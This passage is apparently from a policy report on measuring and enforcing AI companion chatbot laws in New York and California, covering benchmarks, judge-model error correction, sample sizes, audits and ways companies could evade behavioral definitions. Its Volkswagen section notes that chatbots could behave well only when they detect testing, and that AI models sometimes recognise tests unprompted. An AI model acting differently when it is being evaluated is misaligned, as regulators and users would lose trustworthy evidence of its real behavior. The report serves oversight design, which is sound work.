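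A high score is evidence that a chatbot meets someone's social needs, but weaker evidence of how the chatbot behaves, because a person can feel close to a plain assistant or feel nothing for a virtual partner. Banks also recruited people who already used AI socially, so the scores can't measure how common such connections are.

People who read a chatbot conversation may react differently from the person who had it. For *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 conversations in which a chatbot showed one of 16 assigned behaviors, including a neutral control, and asked people in four countries to rate them. These readers found chatbots less likable and less trustworthy when they showed companionship behaviors, such as validation or claims to have emotions. Women and older people reacted more negatively than others. If a law refers to a "reasonable person", the result of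 a test could therefore depend on who is on the panel and whether they had the conversation or only read a transcript.

*CompanionBench* (2026) tests how well chatbots provide companionship in Chinese and English, including skills such as challenging the user when appropriate. Models made for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they are among the products that companion laws most clearly cover. A high score would therefore be a bad criterion for coverage.

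### When judge models disagree

A test with thousands of conversations needs a judge model, because people can't read them all. Ibrahim and colleagues used three judge models and counted a behavior only if at least two found it. In most cases, the judges agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the judges can detect claims of a personal history, but much weaker evidence for empathy, where the human raters agreed barely more often than chance.

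The choice of judge can also change the result. Singh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 score the same CoMPASS replies. Claude gave 52.4% of them a 0, while GPT-5.2 gave 8.9% a 0 and usually chose 1, the score for a neutral reply. The businesslike conversations averaged 0.29 with Claude as judge and 1.21 with GPT-5.2. If a regulator had set the legal level at 1, these ordinary conversations would have averaged well below it when scored by Claude and above it when scored by GPT-5.2.

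The two judges reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons between an escalating user and a businesslike one, but they ranked the eight models almost identically. A test like this is therefore better for comparing products than for checking whether one product exceeds a fixed level.

The judges' scores are less reliable for comparing two versions of the same product, which the law often requires. Across all the conversations, the scores had a correlation of 0.80, but this mostly reflected the large differences between models. Within a single model, the average correlation was only 0.47. An operator that wants to know whether an update made its assistant warmer should therefore have people check a sample from both versions.

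### Correcting the rate

Even a good judge model can produce mostly false alarms when the behavior is rare. Suppose a chatbot asks an unprompted emotional question in 1% of conversations. The judge catches 90% of these cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the other conversations (its specificity). In 10,000 conversations:

- 100 contain such a question, and the judge flags 90 of them.
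- 9,900 don't, and the judge wrongly flags 495 of them.

The judge flags 585 conversations, or 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. Only 15% of the flags are right (90 / 585).

If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can recover the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Let θ be the true rate, p the share of flagged conversations, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The flags consist of correct ones and false alarms:

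p = s × θ + (1 − c) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01, which is the true rate of 1%.

In practice, nobody knows the error rates exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a sample with known correct labels, and publishing the corrected rate with a confidence interval. For a rare behavior, a small change in the specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If the tester in the example assumed a specificity of 96%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. At 94%, it would be −0.2%, which is impossible. To estimate the specificity with a standard error of about one percentage point, the tester would have to label around 500 conversations that don't contain the behavior.

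Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the same correction to a judge that checked whether recommended products and films existed in a catalog. For the films, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The labeling form also showed the judge's verdict, which can bias people toward agreeing with it. People rating chatbot conversations should therefore label them before seeing the judge's verdict.

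A weak judge makes the problem worse because any error in the numerator is divided by s + c − 1. This is 0.85 in the example, but with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70% it would be 0.30, and the same error would have almost three times the effect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the bias can also become severe when a tester reuses error rates measured on a different model. An auditor shouldn't assume that a judge calibrated on last year's assistant is equally accurate on this year's.

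When the behavior is rare, it is often better to use the judge as a filter and have people read every conversation it flags. In the example, they would read 585 conversations instead of 10,000 and find 90 real cases. Dividing 90 by the judge's sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 cases in total, which doesn't depend on the judge's specificity. The tester still has to know what share of real cases the judge misses. Conversations like those in CompanionSim could help measure this, because the chatbot was told which behavior to show, but deliberate examples are probably easier to spot than spontaneous ones.

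### How many conversations to run

If a tester finds no case in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be about 1%, as in the earlier example of capability testing. In general, when n independent conversations contain no case, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 conversations without a case, and people or a very accurate judge would have to check them all.

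A test can find cases of the behavior without settling whether the system's rate is above or below the legal level. Suppose the level is 1% and people confirm 12 cases in 1,000 conversations. The measured rate is 1.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%. An operator required to prove that its rate is below 1% would fail, and so would a state required to prove that the rate is above it. A law that sets a level should therefore specify who bears the burden of proof and how certain the result must be. Measuring a rate of 1.2% to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence would take more than 11,000 conversations.

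Testers can't get around this by counting every reply as a separate test, because replies in the same conversation tend to resemble each other. In CoMPASS, differences between conversations accounted for about 18% of the variation that the experimental design didn't explain. By a standard formula, the 12 replies in a full conversation then provide about as much information as four independent ones (12 / (1 + 11 × 0.18) ≈ 4).

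### "At any point" and "on average"

Article 48's ban on certain outputs "at any point" needs a different test from a definition based on average behavior.

If a rule depends on an average, the sample has to resemble real use, and the tester has to correct for the judge's errors. If a rule bans any occurrence, one confirmed example is enough to show a violation. The tester should search for it where it is most likely, with lonely users, long conversations and a full memory. The test users don't have to match the real mix of users, and the judge's false alarm rate doesn't matter as long as people check each flag. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the behavior never occurs, especially if the system detects that it is being tested.

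Conversation length also matters much more for a ban. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of containing flattery, a 12-reply conversation has a 1.2% chance of containing some, and a 200-reply one has an 18% chance. These figures assume replies are independent. If flattery comes in bursts, fewer conversations will contain it, but those that do will contain more.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies would flag at least one reply in 46% of harmless 12-reply conversations (1 − 0.95^12). An operator that counted every flagged conversation as a violation would greatly overestimate the number of violations.

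SB 1119 falls between the two kinds of rule because it requires only "reasonable measures" against, for example, excessive flattery or encouraging children to rely on a chatbot for emotional support. One bad reply doesn't show that the measures were unreasonable, but they can still be unreasonable when the average rate of bad replies is low, if the operator ignored a known problem. The best evidence would be the rate before and after each measure, including for the children most at risk. The maximum penalty is $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so after a violation the state would need to count the affected children rather than the bad replies.

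### Who would run the tests

Under SB 1119, the operator does most of the testing. According to the text in GovBuddy, the operator must cite in its risk assessment the public benchmarks it consulted and describe any tests it ran itself. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify that choice. This requirement is useful because none of the benchmarks above covers everything on the law's list, and CoMPASS left out children.

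An operator's first independent audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a companion chatbot, whichever is later, and further audits follow every two years. The auditor reports whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes how the operator tested its safeguards. The lead auditor signs the results under penalty of perjury and may not have a financial interest in the operator or accept a fee that depends on the outcome. If another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027, a second version of this section of the law applies, which leaves out the signature and independence rules.

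These audits may mostly be document reviews. The auditor has a right to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the work, but the law doesn't expressly require new test conversations or access to the model and chat logs. The operator may also restrict copying and note-taking to protect trade secrets or privacy. An auditor could confirm that the operator ran 300 conversations and found no flattery, but miss that every simulated user asked about spreadsheets, where flattery is unlikely. A better audit would repeat some of the tests with simulated users and a judge model that the auditor chose.

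The audits also don't determine whether a product is a companion chatbot. A company that wrongly believes its assistant is outside the definition won't commission an audit.

California's attorney general receives a summary of each audit within 30 business days and can obtain the full report "for cause", with trade secrets removed. The full report remains confidential, but the operator must publish a high-level summary. By 2028, the attorney general must set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots, and these complaints could help officials decide which chatbots to examine.

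Officials can run some tests without the operator's help. Like Rauh and colleagues, they can buy a phone, open an account and record what the app does, which may be enough to prove that a banned output occurred. To prove a claim about the app's average behavior, they need to know what real users ask and how often, which requires the operator's logs or a reliable summary of them.

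## How behavioral definitions can be evaded

A company that wants to leave a law's scope can read the definition and work out what to change. Sometimes the legislature wanted that change. An operator that retrains its chatbot to stop begging teenagers not to log off has complied, whatever its motives. A change is evasion if it frees the company from its duties while users face much the same risk as before. By that standard, the Chinese companies that removed companion characters from their assistants mostly complied.

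Where the legislature puts a behavior in the law also matters, because a company that drops a behavior listed in the scope definition can escape duties that have little to do with that behavior.

### Dropping one of three acts

New York's Article 47 is the easiest companion law to evade in this way because, according to the New York State Senate text, a system must perform all three listed acts to be covered. A virtual girlfriend that remembers everything and professes love every night falls outside the law if it never asks an unprompted question about feelings. Its operator is then free of the main duties that the radio station WSHU (2025) lists, which are to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to a crisis center and remind them every three hours that they aren't talking to a human.

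A company could evade a definition based on unsolicited emotional questions while losing little. Such questions help keep a conversation going, but the company's app could instead make statements like "You sounded lonely yesterday," which most people would answer anyway. The company could also have new customers tick a box requesting a nightly check-in, then argue that they had solicited every question. Users would be hardly any safer, and those in a crisis could be worse off.

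The same change achieves little elsewhere. Article 48 covers unprompted "content regarding the user's emotions", so the remark about loneliness could still break the law if the user is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that California's definition doesn't mention unsolicited prompts. Removing a chatbot's memory might work there, because Eichen and Leong read the definition as requiring the ability to recall past interactions. That would hurt a companion app's business much more, since few people pay for a companion that doesn't remember them. It would also be closer to real compliance, although the trial by Kirk and colleagues found that memory had little effect on how attached people became.

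### New labels and disclaimers

A company could rename its virtual friend a "personal productivity coach" to try to qualify for Article 47's exemption, which covers systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. A product must meet both conditions, so new advertising isn't enough if the product is still designed as a companion. But adding a calendar and a to-do list would make the company's claim harder to refute. The company would lose customers because it could no longer advertise what they are looking for. Those who still found the app would talk to the same character with less warning of what it was.

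In California, relabeling a chatbot does not by itself change whether the law covers it, because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do and the exemption depends on how people use it.

Disclaimers are even less effective for evading the definition. Article 47 requires operators to remind users that they are talking to a machine, so giving that reminder can't exempt an operator from the law. Under Article 48, a notice mainly helps an operator defend against a claim that its chatbot deceived minors about being a machine.

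A notice that the app is for adults only doesn't work either. Eichen and Leong report that California's proposed rules on age checks reject both self-declared ages and age limits in the terms of service. Article 48's temporary rules let an operator rely on a user's self-declared age only if the user claims to be a minor.

In California, an operator that checks ages and excludes minors escapes nearly all of SB 1119. It only has to keep checking and publish how it does so. If the checks are reliable, this isn't evasion, because the children the law protects no longer use the product. The operator loses its young customers and probably some adults who dislike the check. SB 243's crisis protocol still covers the adults who stay.

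### Letting users write the characters

The operator of an app that hosts user-written characters can argue that it never designed a companion. This argument has some force under Article 47, which uses the word "designed", but it is weak under SB 243. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes a companion chatbot platform as one that "allows a user to engage with companion chatbots", which fits a host whose users write every character. Article 48 applies based on what the system generates, so it doesn't matter who wrote the character.

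Hosting user-written characters saves a company the work of writing them, but it has to police thousands of personas it has never tested. Users may be less safe than with a few built-in characters, because a stranger can write a persona that encourages secrecy or self-harm.

### Dividing the service between companies

Companies could also try to evade Article 47 by dividing its three acts among themselves, so that no company's software performs all three. One company could run the chat, another could store the memories, and a third could send an evening notification to ask how the user feels.

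Article 47's definition of an operator includes affiliates and subsidiaries, so dividing the work among companies in one corporate group should achieve little. Three independent companies would have a better argument, but a court could still treat their software as one "system" if users experience it as a single app. Dividing the work this way would be expensive, since each company needs a profit and depends on the others. It would also expose users' secrets to more companies without changing the conversation.

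A large company could try to avoid the audits in California's SB 1119 by putting its companion app in a subsidiary with sales of $50 million. The bill exempts operators with revenue below $500 million from audits, and its text in GovBuddy doesn't expressly add the revenue of affiliates. New York's law on frontier models, the final RAISE Act, avoids this problem by counting a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates" (New York State Legislature, *A. 9449*).

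SB 1119's default limit of two hours a day for children applies to chatbots "under the operator's control". A parent company with three subsidiaries, each running its own app, could argue that a child may spend two hours a day on each app. A court might reject this by finding that the parent company controls all three, but the legislature could have settled the matter by counting affiliates together.

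### Avoiding compute thresholds and capability tests

Developers can avoid a compute threshold by training just below it. In the Aspen handbook's entries on general-purpose AI, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues warn that the EU's threshold may simply encourage this. Estimates by Ho and colleagues imply that a developer who stops 10% below the threshold gives up only about 0.02 units of capability (0.39 × log10(1/0.9)), which the best models gain in about 12 days.

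A low compute total doesn't prove that a developer was avoiding the law, because efficient training also lowers the total, as it did for most of the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan described. backslashN thinks this efficiency is bad for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because dangerous models may soon need no more chips than an unmonitored developer has.

Companies can now lawfully use distillation to avoid regulation in New York as well as California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final RAISE Act drops the original's clause on distilled models. A company that distills its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because it trained that model, but one that distills someone else's may escape the law entirely. Lenhart and colleagues add that California's definition would miss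 a group of small models that are more capable together than separately.

With a capability test, the developer can evade the definition by testing the model poorly, without changing the model. Lenhart and colleagues also see this risk in the EU.

| Basis of the definition | Cheap way to avoid it | What really changes | How officials could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Train just below the line, or distill | The compute used, but not much of the capability | Hardware records for compute; tracing the training data for distillation |
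| Capability | Test with little effort | Only the evidence | Independent tests with access to the model |
| Behavior | Drop one listed act, or behave well only during tests | One act, or only the test results | Undisclosed tests and samples of real conversations |

### Volkswagen's cars under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved well only under test. The company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving, cars with 2.0-liter engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, and those with 3.0-liter engines emitted up to nine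 times the permitted amount.

Volkswagen's software could recognize the EPA's pollution test because the procedure was public and always the same. A car on a test stand runs through a set pattern of speeds while nobody steers. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the violation notice, which lists steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure among the signals the software used.

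The EPA's routine checks, which included laboratory tests of a few dozen vehicles a year, didn't find the problem. A nonprofit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three European diesels: a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5. The results from the road didn't match those from the laboratory. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits this work with raising the questions that led both agencies to investigate. In September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained "defeat devices".

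Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The two payments come to about $7,300 per car, not counting its other settlements. A week after its first notice of violation, EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices from then on.

A companion app's developer could cheat by making the app behave differently for accounts that seem to belong to testers. The developer could also train the chatbot to do well on the messages in a public benchmark, which doesn't require identifying testers. AI models can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently during it, even if nobody intended them to.

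The Clean Air Act limits emissions and separately bans defeat devices. Neither Article 48 nor SB 1119 has a comparable ban. Under either one, officials could punish the bad behavior if they discovered it, but a separate ban would let them act on the code or instructions that make a chatbot behave differently during testing. The ban would require almost nothing of honest operators.

### Checking what happens outside the test

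Officials can run the equivalent of a road test by opening ordinary accounts that the operator doesn't recognize as theirs. In New York, they can test the version for minors without posing as children, because an adult who declines the age check should get that version.

The main drawback of undisclosed testing is the time it takes. A California Legislature analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide and lists the number of operators in the state as unknown. Testing 100 apps with three accounts each, four times a year, would take 1,200 rounds of conversation, and some behaviors appear only after weeks. The testers would probably also violate many apps' terms of service, so a legislature should explicitly authorize the practice.

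Sampling real conversations is harder to cheat, because an operator can't prepare its chatbot for a conversation that has already happened, but it is also far more intrusive. A sample from a companion app will include affairs, illnesses and suicidal thoughts, and removing names doesn't help much if the story identifies the person. Asking users for consent would be fairer, but the people with the most intimate conversations may be the most likely to refuse, and the sample would then miss much of the behavior the law is meant to regulate.

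As a reasonable compromise, officials could pick random conversations by number, and the operator could label them on its own servers with a judge model the officials chose. Only the totals would leave the company. Someone would still have to read a few conversations to measure how often the judge model is wrong, and those readers should be under a strict duty of confidentiality. The officials should also choose past dates without warning, because otherwise an operator could improve its chatbot just for the sampling period.

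Officials can check a chatbot's past behavior only if the records still exist. SB 1119 requires operators to keep the documents needed for an audit for as long as they offer the chatbot and for five years afterward. After certain crises involving a child, they must also keep the conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. They don't have to keep ordinary conversations, so an official who suspects that a chatbot flattered children in March may find no logs from March.

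Requiring companies to keep every conversation would create a large store of private information that hackers could steal. Keeping a dated history of model versions, system prompts and memory settings would be much safer. Officials could use it to see whether an operator changed its chatbot just before an audit, and perhaps to run an earlier version again. To rerun an earlier version, the operator would need its supplier to keep old models available, which costs money.

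Article 48 creates a similar problem by requiring operators to delete the information they collect for an age check immediately afterward, unless they need it to comply with the law. This protects users, but it may leave little evidence of whether an operator checked ages properly.

### Article 48's clauses against avoidance

New York's legislature seems to have expected companies to look for ways around Article 48. The New York State Senate text lets the attorney general add, by regulation, any design feature that simulates companionship or an interpersonal relationship, or that deceives minors. For example, if an app replaced emotional appeals with a virtual pet that visibly weakens when a child stays away, and the existing clauses didn't cover the pet, the attorney general could issue a regulation that did.

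The legislature dropped the promotion of violence against others from the list in June, and the attorney general probably couldn't use this power to restore it, because encouraging an attack doesn't simulate a relationship. Regulations also take time, and companies can challenge each one on free speech grounds. SB 1119 gives California's attorney general no such power. An earlier version would have required regulations on auditors' ethics, eligibility and procedures, but the enacted text omits even that requirement.

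Another clause, Article 48's rule on joint liability, deals with corporate structure. Suppose a parent company owns the model and collects the profits, while a subsidiary with $1 million in assets runs the app. If a court imposes a $20 million penalty, the subsidiary can't pay it. The rule lets the state collect from the parent, but only if the companies set up this structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".

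The state has to prove that purpose, which is difficult because companies also create subsidiaries for ordinary reasons such as taxes or outside investors. The word "unreasonably" protects those companies, but it leaves them less certain whether the clause applies to them. The clause also doesn't cover independent companies that divide a service by contract. And it only helps the state collect for a violation, so it can't extend the law to a product the law doesn't already cover.

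Article 48 voids contract terms that waive liability or make it harder to enforce. Because the company behind a popular app might accept the fines as a business expense, the attorney general can also ask a court to take away the profits from a violation and order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Levy reports that the remedies could include shutting down the chatbot.

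### Precise rules and open standards

Legal scholars have long studied why precise laws are easier to avoid. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, is decided before people act. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unsafe speed, a court decides the content when it judges what someone did. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule because they can find out more easily what it requires.

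Kaplow separates the amount of detail in a law from the question of whether it is a rule or a standard. Article 48 has a long list, but "flattery" is still a standard because nobody has yet settled what it covers. The twelve-hour limit on using personal information is a rule, but a company can work around it. Its app could ask a child every morning, "Is there anything I should know today?" and let the child repeat yesterday's worries. The information would then fall within the limit again, and the question doesn't mention feelings.

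California's SB 1119 uses a standard for a similar problem. For children aged 16 or older, it allows memory by default only with controls that provide "effective guardrails" against weakening the operator's safety measures. Asking the child to repeat everything each morning wouldn't make the guardrails effective. But operators can't be sure in advance what would, so each has to pay its own lawyers and researchers to guess. Large companies can also influence such a standard, because courts may look at common industry practice to decide what is reasonable.

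Another response, used in tax law, is to judge a transaction by its substance instead of its form. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer created a company that existed for six days, solely to move shares to herself at a lower tax rate. The steps fitted the statute's words, but the Supreme Court refused to treat them as a genuine reorganization because they had no business purpose. A court could similarly ignore the division of a companion app into three companies if the division's only purpose was to escape Article 47.

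This approach is riskier in chatbot law than in tax law. A company that loses a tax case normally owes the tax it would have paid anyway, perhaps with a penalty. A chatbot law may restrict speech, and courts are less willing to let officials extend such a law beyond its words. The approach also does little against a company that actually removes one of the three acts, because the statute applies only when all three are present.

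General consumer protection laws already provide an open-ended standard that applies alongside more specific AI laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Levy. A company that redesigns its product to fall outside an AI companion law could therefore still face claims under consumer protection law.

A legislature could also combine the two kinds of law by letting officials fine companies for listed behavior without first ordering them to stop, and adding an open clause for anything with substantially the same effect on users. Under the open clause, officials could order a company to stop but could fine it only if it ignored the order. The first users of a new manipulative feature would have no protection until officials issued the order, but a company would know what it had to change before it faced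 a penalty.
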